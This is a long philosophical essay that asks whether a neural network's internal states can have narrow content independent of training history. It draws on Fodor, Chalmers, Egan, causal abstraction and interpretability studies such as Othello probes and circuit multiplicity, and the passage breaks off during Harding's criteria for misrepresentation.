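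Burge's reply is plausible for hearts, but it depends on a normal environment, and a network has at least two candidates for that, the inputs it receives now and the inputs it received in training. Only the second involves training history. Neither distinguishes the two teams' units, because nobody is using the networks now and both were trained on the same pictures. To tell the units apart, Burge would have to count the labellers as part of the environment.

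Fodor later weakened his premise. He allowed that some external properties affect causal powers, such as being a planet, while others don't, such as belonging to a universe in which a certain coin landed heads. By 1995 he no longer thought that narrow content mattered much to psychology.

The premise that content causes behaviour is arguably the weakest one for networks. Both units stay silent for a green circle because z = −0.4, and this explanation doesn't mention content. The causal argument shows that the two networks share whatever explains the silence. But they already share their weights and activations, and the argument doesn't require them to also share something that determines when the unit is in error.

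### A function from histories to contents

Stephen White and Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function that takes a context and returns a broad content. The two Oscars share a function that returns H₂O for a life on Earth and XYZ for a life on Twin Earth. The context has to include where the thinker acquired the concept, or the function would give the wrong result for an Oscar who moved to Twin Earth overnight.

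For the shape-and-colour unit, the function f would include these two entries:

f(the labels marked shape) = "circle"

f(the labels marked colour) = "red"

White distinguished the context in which a thinker acquires a concept from the context in which they use it. In his version, the first function would take the shape team's history and return a second function, which takes the picture now in front of the network and returns "this picture shows a circle".

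Both units have the same f, since f lists what the unit would represent under each history without specifying which one occurred. By the usual definition, f is therefore narrow. The claim "this unit has function f" is true whatever the network's past, but it doesn't tell us what the unit represents unless we also know that past. It also doesn't settle the case of the green circle. Fodor recognised that such functions have no truth conditions of their own, and that we can't express them in English, because the English words we would use have broad contents.

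The function f is also hard to write down. The two entries above assume that the labellers' practice fixes content. A teleosemanticist who thinks that selection gave both units the content "red circle" would put "red circle" in both entries. So f can't replace a theory of historical content, because we need such a theory to calculate f's values.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker raise a related problem about which contexts to include. If f covers every history that could have produced these weights, it covers strange ones, such as one in which another team trained an identical network on chemical plant readings that happened to form the same arrays of numbers. For that history, f would have to return something about valves. We could exclude such histories by requiring that s tracks shape and c tracks colour, but that would use the content of earlier layers to define the content of this one.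 Requiring instead that the unit keep its narrow content would be circular.

### Contents with a centre

Chalmers (1995), in *The Components of Content*, tries to give narrow content its own truth conditions. He uses centred worlds, which are possible worlds with one individual and one time marked as the centre. The primary intension of a concept is a function

f₁: W* → R

where W* is the set of centred worlds and R is the set of things that concepts can refer to. To find its value, suppose that a centred world turns out to be the actual one, and ask what the concept would then refer to. If the lakes turned out to contain XYZ, "water" would refer to XYZ. The secondary intension takes the actual world as settled and asks about worlds that might have existed instead. Since our lakes contain H₂O, it picks out H₂O in all of them. The two Oscars differ in their secondary intensions but share a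 primary one.

Chalmers says that the primary intension of "water" picks out, roughly, the dominant clear, drinkable liquid in the environment that is suitably causally related to the thinker. That relation might include past contact with the liquid, but a content can be about the past without depending on it. For example, a duplicate of you created this morning could share the content, in Chalmers's sense, of your phrase "the town where I was born", even though no town would fit the description in the duplicate's case.

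This suggests that both teams' units could share the content "the property that my training labels marked is present". Suppose both networks receive a green circle and neither unit fires. With the shape team's network at the centre, the property is being a circle, so the unit is wrong not to fire. With the colour team's network at the centre, the property is being red, so the unit is right not to fire. The shared content gives different verdicts for the two networks, which is probably the best that narrow content can do with this case. But to reach either verdict we still have to know which property the labels marked, so training history still determines whether the unit is right, even though it no longer determines what the unit represents.

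It's also doubtful that a unit that adds two numbers represents anything about its own labels. Chalmers finds a primary intension by asking what a thinker would conclude if the world turned out a certain way, and the unit doesn't draw conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar doubt about applying his method to animals. If we define the unit's content by how it would respond, the content is whatever would make it fire, so the unit can never be wrong. A language model can at least answer questions about lakes full of XYZ, and its answers might be evidence about what it means by "water", but they wouldn't show what a particular direction in one of its layers represents.

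### Conceptual role

Another approach is to define a state's content by its relations to the system's other internal states. Block calls the part that a state plays in reasoning and decision-making its conceptual role. The idea works best for logical words. Suppose someone tends to believe P\*Q when they believe both P and Q, and tends to believe both P and Q when they believe P\*Q. It seems reasonable to conclude that \* means "and", without knowing how the person learned it.

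Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply this approach to language models. They argue that meaning arises from how internal states relate to each other, so one has to examine those states to determine it and cannot infer it from a model's architecture, training data or objective. If they are right, studying only the finished network is the correct method as well as a convenient one.

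Defining content by conceptual role has two well-known problems. The first is holism. If every relation between states counts, almost any change of belief changes the meaning of everything. A single further training step slightly changes most of a network's weights, so on a strict version of the theory it would change every content in the network. The role theorist can reply that similar roles are enough, but then has to say how similar. The second problem is that a role doesn't determine what would make a state true. Block asked whether narrow content of this kind is really content, and left the question open.

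Even whether a unit in a network computes "and" depends on what firing stands for. Suppose a unit fires only when both of its inputs fire. If firing stands for "true", the unit computes "and". If firing stands for "false", it computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. In the example with P and Q, we used the word "believes" to mark which state counted as accepting a sentence. A network's activations have no such label, so we have to infer what counts as acceptance from their downstream effects, and perhaps from what people do with the output.

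### Structural correspondence

Vehicles might get their content from relations among them that mirror relations in the world. A structural correspondence is a map m from vehicles to things that preserves relations, so that if vehicles a and b stand in relation R, then m(a) and m(b) stand in a matching relation S. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a study in which Abdou and colleagues looked for such a map by comparing the activations that colour words produce in the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with a standard three-dimensional scheme for colours. They found a modest but statistically significant match.

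Such maps are too easy to find, as Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out. We can pair any seven activation vectors with any seven objects, however we like. If we then define S as the relation that two objects stand in whenever their partners stand in R, the match is perfect. Unless we restrict what S can be, we can learn only the number of items from structure. Williams notes that this kind of worry goes back at least to 1928.

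Restricting S to natural relations, such as one day being next to another, helps but doesn't determine what the network represents. Seven points on a circle, like those for the days of the week in some language models, can be matched to the seven days in 14 ways that keep neighbouring days together, since we can start from any day and go round in either direction. The same circle would also fit the seven notes of a major scale.

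A structuralist can reply that real models have many more relations than this. The points for Saturday and Sunday relate to the point for "office" differently from the point for Tuesday, which rules out most of the 14 maps. With thousands of concepts, perhaps only one map onto familiar things fits at all well. This is a good reply, because a match that rich is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, relations don't determine which of two domains a model represents if both domains share all the relevant ones, as water and XYZ do in Putnam's story. This would still be true if separately trained models converged on the same geometry, because the same alternatives would fit all of them.

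Williams agrees that correspondence alone doesn't ground content, and says the system must also exploit the correspondence in a way that explains why it succeeds at some task. His best example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other. On some models of route planning, the rat's brain runs through these cells in advance to find a short path, and it succeeds because the connections between them match the layout of the rat's surroundings.

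This condition also helps avoid mistaking one correspondence for another. The activations for colour words may match the colours only because they match patterns in how people write about colours, which in turn match the colours. If the patterns of writing explain the model's success, the activations represent facts about text, as Mallory concludes for Word2Vec.

Researchers can test part of the exploitation condition on a finished network by distorting the geometry and checking whether performance falls. But they need a standard for good performance. For a language model, the standard could be the training objective, which is a fact about the model's history, or how useful its answers are to the people now using it. Under the second standard, the content based on exploited structure can be ahistorical, but it isn't narrow, because the standard refers to people outside the network.

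### Mirror Man

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020), in *Précis of narrow content*, summarise an argument from their book in which the duplicates are two thoughts in one head, rather than the separate people or networks discussed so far.

One argument about narrow content starts from the idea that a content determines whether a thought is true at an index, which is a list of circumstances such as a world, a person and a time. Contents are narrow if two thoughts always have the same content when they are alike in themselves and in how they relate to the rest of the thinker's inner life. The argument also requires that a thought's content, together with the circumstances in which it occurs, gives the right truth value. The next step is to look for pairs of matching thoughts that differ in truth value even though their indices are the same. Sawyer sets out the steps in detail in *The Nature of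 Content*.

| What the index includes | A pair of matching thoughts that differ in truth |
|---|---|
| World | Oscar and Twin Oscar live in the same universe, and each has a thought he would express as "Water contains hydrogen". Oscar's is true and Twin Oscar's is false. |
| World and thinker | Loop Lady lives the same hundred years over and over, alternating between Earth and Twin Earth. Her thought "Water contains hydrogen" is true in one century and false in the next. |
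| World, thinker and time | Mirror Man's brain and body are perfectly symmetrical. The philosopher Kit Fine stands on one side of him and an exact wax copy stands on the other. Each half of his brain thinks "Kit is human", and only one of these thoughts is true. |

An internalist could add the thought's location to the index, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne then introduce Mirror Angel, who has no location. As a last resort, the internalist could add the thought itself. This blocks every counterexample, because no two thoughts then share an index. But it also makes truth-conditional narrow content trivial to supply, because we could assign one content to every thought anyone has ever had and let the index account for all the differences in truth.

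The Mirror Man case is easier to imagine in a network. Suppose a network has two channels with identical weights. Each has its own camera and its own copy of the shape-and-colour unit, and the network adds the two units' outputs. The left camera faces a red ball, the right camera faces a white ball under a red lamp, and the two images match pixel for pixel, so both units fire. If firing means "that is red", the left unit is correct and the right unit is wrong, even though they are in the same network and have the same activations at the same moment.

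Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, asks what makes Mirror Man one thinker and not a pair of conjoined twins. He also sympathises with Stalnaker's doubt that we can pick out a single thought in a brain before we know its content. This doubt has less force for networks, where a researcher can identify a unit by its layer and number without knowing what it represents. But the question of whether there is one thinker or two also applies to networks. Channels that meet only in a final sum could easily count as two networks in one file, and the index could then distinguish them.

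Jerzak also wonders whether left and right themselves could account for the difference in content. If content depended on the thinker's insides plus one fact about orientation, it would be much closer to narrow content than to the wide content Putnam and Burge described. The nearest equivalent in the network is the order in which the file stores the two channels. But we could swap the channels, along with their connections, without changing anything the network computes, so it's hard to see how their order could decide which unit is in error.

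Sawyer's reply is more useful for interpretability. She separates what a thought represents from the particular thing it is applied to. Suppose Alfred points at a zebra called Zed and thinks "that is a zebra", and in another situation has the same thought about a disguised donkey called Dez. The content is the same both times, but it is true of Zed and false of Dez. Mirror Man's two thoughts can share a content in this sense, and so can the two units, since "is red" is true of one ball and false of the other. Researchers already talk this way about transformers, which apply the same weights at every position in a text. They say that the same feature is active at two positions without supposing that its content has changed. Sawyer's reply therefore seems to answer the two-camera case, though she rejects narrow content on other grounds.

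She also thinks that, from Mirror Man onwards, the argument works only for thoughts that involve something like pointing. Training history suggests an exception. Suppose the shape team labelled the pictures for the left channel and the colour team labelled those for the right. Both teams used the same pictures and the same column of 0s and 1s, so the weights still match. Now show both cameras a green circle. Neither unit fires. If the labellers' practice fixes content, the left unit is wrong about a circle and the right unit is correct about red. The units are applied to the same thing but differ in what they represent, and no narrow content can produce both verdicts. An internalist can deny that the labels affected content. But anyone who wants the left unit to count as wrong can't base that verdict on the inside of the network, because the right unit has the same inside.

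Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content’s "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, deny that matching thoughts must share a content. Each of Mirror Man's thoughts might be about the person who caused *this* experience, with "this" picking out a different experience in each half of his brain. Both experiences are inside him, so the contents can differ while still depending only on what is inside him. They add that a content must be something the thinker actually represents, which rules out tricks such as assigning the same content to every thought.

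This may well save internalism about minds, but it creates a serious problem for interpretability. If content depends on which particular activation occurs, and not just on what the activation is like, then two copies of a file running on two machines can differ in content. Researchers who publish a finding about GPT-2 expect it to hold for every copy of GPT-2, and narrow content was attractive mainly because all copies would share it.

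Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, instead assigns contents only to whole thinkers, because he doubts that thoughts are items located inside people. He thinks this strengthens the case against internalism, since the internalist can no longer answer the Mirror Man case by adding the thought to the index. Interpretability researchers could hardly adopt this view, since most of their claims are about parts of networks.

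Mirror Man is a serious problem for narrow contents that are meant to be true or false at a time and place. It is a much smaller problem for contents like "is red" or "is in French", which are true or false *of* things. Claims about features mostly need this second kind of content, which faces the older problem of deciding whether the content is "red" or "circle".

### Where the inside ends

Narrow content also requires a boundary between a system's inside and outside. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, doubt that the idea of an internal duplicate carries over easily from people to AI systems. They ask whether two copies of a network are duplicates if they run on computers with different computing power, and whether a database that a system regularly consults is inside it. We can settle the first question by stipulating that only the architecture,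 weights and activations count. But this puts the database outside, so moving a fact from the weights into a lookup table would make it external even if the system gave all the same answers.

Cappelen and Dever also offer internalists some encouragement by arguing that human words have broad contents partly because we happen to behave in certain ways, such as accepting correction from experts. A community that behaved differently could have had narrow contents, so Burge could be right about people without being right about networks. But nobody should accept that a pet rock means "it's snowing" because of where its quartz crystals are, and a theory on which activation geometry fixes content has to explain why it is more plausible than that. For GPT-3, Cappelen and Dever speculatively suggest a historical account, on which what it means might depend on how Common Crawl, a web archive that supplied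 training text, extracted and stored that text.

The boundary matters in practice because of the tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens and uses a table, normally stored separately from the weights, to give each token a number. The network receives only these numbers, and the tokenizer turns the numbers the network returns back into text. Suppose one company's table lists "hot" as 812 and "cold" as 3307. A second company takes the same training text, swaps the two words throughout, and swaps their numbers in the table. Its network receives the same sequence of numbers, so with the same random seed it ends up with exactly the same weights. Yet the first company's model completes "Ice is" with "cold", while the second's completes it with "hot".

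Researchers often label a direction by looking at the text that activates it most strongly, or at the tokens it makes more likely. They could therefore label the same direction "cold" in one model and "hot" in the other, only because the tokenizers differ. If only the weights and activations count as inside, a narrow claim about this direction can mention token 3307 but not the word "cold".

It is reasonable to count the tokenizer as part of the network, since a language model can't process text without one, but the tokenizer connects numbers only to strings of characters. English speakers connect the string "cold" to low temperatures. They made that connection when they wrote the training text, and still make it when they read the model's answers. A claim that relies on the tokenizer and on how present users understand the model's words is not strictly narrow, but it doesn't have to mention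 training.

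## Can a description of the computation replace content?

Another way to leave training out is to describe what a network computes without saying what it represents. Both teams' units compute 0.3s + 0.7c and fire when the result is above zero, whatever the labels meant. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether a theory of a mind could consist only of such a description. Much of that argument has been about David Marr's theory of vision.

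### The dispute over Marr

Marr proposed that early vision finds edges by calculating ∇²G ∗ I, where I is the image (the light intensities that reach the eye), G blurs it slightly, and ∇² measures how sharply the brightness curves at each point. An edge is likely wherever the result passes through zero. For example, suppose a row of intensities is 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. Leaving out the blur, the result for each of the four middle entries is its left neighbour plus its right neighbour minus twice the entry itself. This gives 0, 40, −40, 0, which passes through zero between 40 and −40, where the brightness jumps from 10 to 50.

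Marr described the later stages of vision as representing things in the world, such as surfaces and their depth. In 1986 Tyler Burge argued that these contents depend on the environment. In his example, thin shadows normally cause a certain visual state in one person. Occasionally a crack of the same size causes it, and she mistakes the crack for a shadow. A second, physically identical person lives in surroundings where cracks normally cause the state. Burge concludes that the state represents a shadow in the first person and a crack in the second. He thinks Marr's theory requires this, because the theory appeals to what the surroundings are normally like to explain how vision gets things right.

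Gabriel Segal replied in 1989 that Marr's theory gives both people the same, more general content covering both cracks and shadows, which he called "crackdow". Neither person can tell cracks from shadows, so their behaviour gives no reason to assign a narrower content. The drawback is that the first person no longer makes a mistake when she sees a crack, just as "cat or crumpled paper" turned an apparent error into a correct representation.

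Frances Egan rejected Burge and Segal's shared assumption that the theory depends on contents like these. On her view, the theory's central claim is that a mechanism computes a certain mathematical function. The same calculation would find a jump in a row of air pressures, so a duplicate of the mechanism inside an ear would fall under the same theory. Talk of edges and shadows belongs to what she calls a gloss, which theorists add to connect the calculation with something they wanted to explain in everyday terms, such as how people see where one object ends and the next begins. They can choose a different gloss for another purpose or environment without changing the theory.

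Egan's view implies that the theory of either unit is just the formula and the threshold, while "circle" is one team's gloss and "red" is the other's. Both units compute the correct value of the function for a green circle, so neither has made a computational error. Training history can then matter only as a reason for preferring one gloss. The view also suits networks better than brains in one respect, because a network's weights and activations are already numbers, whereas a neuroscientist has to decide which physical quantities stand for which numbers.

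Critics object that we often need the gloss to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, such as why a pedestrian stopped at the kerb. The function her visual system computes specifies which outputs follow from which inputs, but with the same function in other surroundings, she might have walked into a wall. To explain why she succeeded, the critics say, we have to add that her visual system correctly represented the kerb's location. Michael Rescorla argues that many explanations in cognitive science depend on representational properties in this way.

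Egan can answer that the function explains the success once we add that jumps in brightness usually occur at the boundaries of objects. This seems right for successes. The added fact is about the environment outside the system, so the explanation isn't narrow, but it can be ahistorical, because an edge detector's success today depends on the edges around it now. The answer is less convincing for failures, because we can describe what the mechanism computed and what was in front of it without implying that the two should have matched.

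### Causal abstraction

Describing a network by the mathematical function it computes is also too coarse for most interpretability research, because many procedures can compute the same function and researchers want to know which procedure the network uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a precise account of when a system carries out a particular algorithm.

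They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one that gives its value from the values of others, and an intervention overrides some of these rules, for example by fixing a variable at 1. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. Let τ translate states of L into states of H, and let ω translate interventions on L into interventions on H. Then H abstracts L if

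τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where Run gives the values of all the variables after the intervention. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't specify where in the network each variable of the algorithm is. A constructive abstraction adds these locations by assigning each variable its own group of units, with no unit in two groups.

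Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both pairs differ. The natural algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. Their hand-built network does this for four inputs x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. Two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), so their sum d₁ is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they differ. Two more units give d₂ for the second pair in the same way. Later layers compute

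y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

and the network answers "yes" if y is 0.

We can use an interchange intervention to test whether the first two units carry out the first check. We run the network on one input, the source, and record the values of those two units. Then we run it on another input, the base, but force the two units to take their source values.

| Run | First pair's units | Second pair's units | y | Answer |
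|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Source: 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Base with the source's first-pair units | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | Yes |

Each input gets "no" on its own, but the combination gets "yes", as the algorithm predicts. In the base, the first pair match and the second pair differ. Replacing "match" with the source's "differ" makes both pairs differ, so the answer should change to "yes".

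Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of base and source combinations for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Here the network and the algorithm agree on all 16 × 16 = 256 combinations. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100 per cent means that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score measures how well the algorithm approximates it.

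Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on a version of this task, no grouping of individual units matched the algorithm, but they found a match after rotating a layer's activation space. They therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted transformations. Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm can then depend on which transformations that class includes.

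Tests of this kind can distinguish networks that behave identically. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), thirty recurrent networks learned to track with 100 per cent accuracy whether a sequence of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried this variable. A set counted if interchange interventions on it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. All thirty compute the same function, so a theory based only on the function would leave out these differences.

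A causal abstraction makes no reference to the past, and internal duplicates share all their causal abstractions. But it describes only the middle of the network and leaves open what the inputs represent. Geiger and colleagues say that the second pair's units represent "those two faces have the same expression" only on the assumption that the inputs represent faces. Without that assumption, we can say only that the units check whether x₃ equals x₄. Someone who accepts this whole analysis can still hold that the inputs represent faces because of the network's training, or because a camera is now pointing at faces.

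### Information and use

We can go a little beyond giving the shape-and-colour unit's formula by asking which property of the picture its output depends on. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of principle about what a state represents. Under the information principle, a state represents X if it correlates with X under the relevant conditions. Under the use principle, a state represents X, roughly, if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. He reports a widespread belief that neither is enough alone. Information works well for perception but poorly for concepts like democracy, and use often leaves several candidates for what a state represents.

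The information in z does not settle whether the unit represents colour or shape. Each of the four pictures gives z a different value (1, 0.4, −0.4 and −1), so anyone who knows z can work out both. A probe with one cut-off identifies the colour perfectly but gets the shape right for at most three of the four pictures, because circles and squares alternate along the scale. A probe with three cut-offs identifies both perfectly.

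The same situation arises in brains. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, discuss an experiment by Mante and colleagues in which two macaques watched moving coloured dots and had to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour. Whichever one the animal had to report, the same population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex carried both, along roughly perpendicular directions in its activity space. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that a single vehicle had two contents and that only the researchers' explanatory interests can single one out, which is close to Egan's view. An interpretability researcher would more likely count the two directions as two vehicles, but z can't be divided this way because it is a single number.

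The use principle does select one of the candidates. The next step in the network depends only on whether z is above zero, which is determined by colour alone. We can confirm this by replacing z for a base picture with z for a source picture. If the network uses colour, the unit should fire whenever the source is red, and this prediction holds in all 16 combinations of base and source. If the network uses shape, the unit should fire whenever the source is a circle, but this holds in only 8. So on this evidence the unit represents red in both teams' networks. If someone later added a part that fired when z was above 0.7, the network would also use information about shape, although the unit would not have changed.

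The description may still refer to training, because Chalmers says "under the relevant conditions" may mean the conditions of training. The training pictures were all red circles and green squares, and both predictions succeed every time on those pictures. We can therefore favour colour over shape only if we count green circles and red squares among the relevant inputs.

### Black or white, mine or yours

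Experiments on Othello show how researchers make this sort of choice in practice. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from records of games, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained probes to read the board from the network's activations, such as whether e4 held a black piece. Non-linear probes did this well. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probe's output for e4 changed from black to white, the network's predicted moves fit a board with a white piece there better than before.

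Linear probes for black and white had done much worse, which suggested that the network stored the board in a non-linear way. But in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues succeeded with linear probes trained to classify pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let m be +1 for the moving player's pieces and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Then m × t is +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one. A network that stores m and t in separate directions therefore contains the colour of every piece, but only as a product, which a linear probe can't compute.

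Storing m makes sense because the network predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for both. Someone who knew how the network was trained might well think of this. But Nanda and colleagues tested it on the finished network, using linear probes and pushing activations along the directions they had found. The training history may have been evidence for the claim, but it was not part of it.

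However, we can't fully determine a network's subject matter from the finished network alone. If the records had come from another game with different pieces but the same pattern of moves, the same training would have produced the same weights. Probes can show that the network tracks whose piece is where, but not that the pieces are Othello discs.

### When several explanations pass

So far the tests on the finished network have favoured one description over another. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether they always do. They trained very small networks on logic gates so that they could list every candidate explanation instead of searching for a good one.

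Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. On average, each circuit's units could be labelled as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables. In tests using interchange interventions, 159 mappings between variables and units scored perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

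Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. A search of just the last few layers of a bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, found 3,209 valid circuits.

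Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In one network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, two of the successful formulas were "A or B, and not both" and "neither 'both' nor 'neither'". These can use the same two units and differ only in whether a high activation counts as true or false. This is the ambiguity between "and" and "or" again. Other explanations differ more seriously, because they place the same step in different units.

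Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses. One is to accept many explanations, as long as each lets us predict and control the network well. Another is to add stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation for using one more unit.

A small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how a stricter test can rule out incomplete circuits. Two nodes, A and B, each copy the same input, and the output is "A or B". Either node alone reproduces the behaviour, so preferring smaller circuits leaves a tie between them. The stricter test sets A to 0 while the input is 1. The complete network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit containing only A outputs 0, so that circuit is wrong. The circuit containing only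 B is wrong for the same reason. We can therefore establish from the finished network alone that the correct description includes both nodes.

This ambiguity also exists in large language models, but nobody has shown that it is as bad there as in the tiny networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour almost equally well, because a large model contains so many combinations of connections that some of them add up to nearly the same result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) changed the inputs while keeping the task the same, in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable, which is fairly harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, and obtained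 circuits that were not interchangeable. The two results are compatible, because changing the analysis may affect the function of the resulting circuit more than changing the inputs does. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model has low confidence in its answer and less common when it has high confidence.

### When the mapping does the work

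*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different problem, which comes from the transformations that causal abstraction permits. It proves that if any reversible transformation of each layer's activations is allowed, then under five assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. This holds at least for interventions that use values the network or algorithm can produce.

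Two of the assumptions matter most. Every layer must preserve enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and every layer must have some activation that leads to each possible output. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then recover the input from the activations, calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs, and pick an activation that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. The network then only supplies information to the mapping, which carries out the algorithm. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the network solves the task.

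Sutter and colleagues used a small three-layer network for the task with two pairs. Linear mappings scored well in the early layers and much worse in the third, but non-linear mappings scored almost perfectly in all three. The non-linear mappings also exceeded 80 per cent on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. One algorithm, which copied the first input before computing the answer, stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of mapping, and the researchers suspect that their mappings were too small for it.

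They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. A non-linear mapping matched this algorithm perfectly to models of every size before training. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the mapping could still align them with the algorithm after training, though less accurately.

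The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings. One reason to do so doesn't depend on training. The later parts of a network start by multiplying activations by weights, so they can easily use linearly stored information. The results partly support this restriction. In the largest of these models, the score for linear mappings rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear mappings for this reason but say they can't justify the choice formally. Some representations also appear to be non-linear, and a linear test would miss them.

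Another remedy is to require a mapping to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, suggesting that it had learned facts about particular names instead of finding a variable in the model. This is a good test, although in their other experiments flexible mappings generalised to held-out data.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tries to tighten the linear restriction by limiting the size of the linear maps, so that they can't turn a faint signal into a strong one. This seems sensible, because *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear mappings can mislead. Rotations failed to find meaningful representations in the paper's harder tasks. A more flexible linear mapping did better, but it could also join unrelated features into a false pathway. In one example,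 the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Would training history remove the ambiguity?

A defender of historical content can't always rely on training to pick out the right explanation when several fit the finished network. The objective for the XOR network scored only its final output, so nothing in training specified whether a high internal activation meant true or false. The two formulas that differ only in this respect fit every checkpoint equally well.

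Training history could matter more when either of two units might perform the same step. The checkpoints might show that one unit learned to compute "A or B" early, which lowered the loss, and that the other only duplicated it later. A follower of Dretske or Millikan would then have a reason to say that computing "A or B" is the first unit's function. But if the network's output now depends only on the second unit, a researcher who wants to know how the network works should study the second. The training history would help explain why the network has these units, while interventions on the finished network would show what they do.

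Examining earlier checkpoints doesn't solve the problem of unrestricted mappings either, because the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly throughout training. If an algorithm appears to be present at every checkpoint, the checkpoints can't show when it formed or what training selected it for. Researchers have to restrict the mappings before they can learn anything from the checkpoints, and they can apply the same restriction to the finished network.

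Knowing what the training data were about could tell us that a network's pieces are Othello discs, or that the shape team's 1 meant "circle", which no test of the computation can do. But knowing the subject of the data would not help us work out which algorithm the network runs, because every algorithm that fits the network would equally be about Othello discs.

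## Can a state be in error if training history is left out?

For a green circle, both teams' units compute −0.4 and do not activate, as the formula 0.3s + 0.7c predicts. If the shape team's unit has made a mistake, the formula doesn't reveal it, because it predicts the unit's output whether or not that output is correct. The same is true of any complete description of what a mechanism does. Suppose a calculator with a wiring fault gives 54 for 7 × 8. A full account of its circuits predicts 54, and nothing in that account makes 54 wrong. The answer is wrong because the calculator is meant to multiply, which is not a fact about its wiring.

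Misrepresentation is therefore the hardest test for a surrogate, an internally fixed description that someone offers in place of historical content. Causal abstraction passes only part of this test. If an algorithm matches a network in 95 per cent of interventions, we could call the other 5 per cent errors. But a longer algorithm with the exceptions written in would match every time, just as "cat or fox in snow" fitted every firing of the cat detector. If we insist on the simpler algorithm, we can define a glitch as a departure from what the network mostly does. That still doesn't cover systematic mistakes, such as those of a calculator that always adds when someone presses ×, since it never departs from what it mostly does.

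### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes error something researchers can test for. One of her examples is BERT, a language model, further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, we need to know when BERT's activations represent a word's part of speech and when they misrepresent it. Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property Z.

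| Criterion | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about Z | Train a probe to predict Z and check it on new inputs |
| Use | The system uses this information to perform its task | Make the probes less certain about Z; the output should get worse |
| Misrepresentation | An activation can be wrong about Z for some input | Move the probes' predictions towards the true answer; if the output gets better, the activation was wrong |

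Information here is a statistical matter. Let H(Z) be our uncertainty about the property before we look at the activations, and H(Z | h) our uncertainty afterwards. The activations then carry this much information about Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

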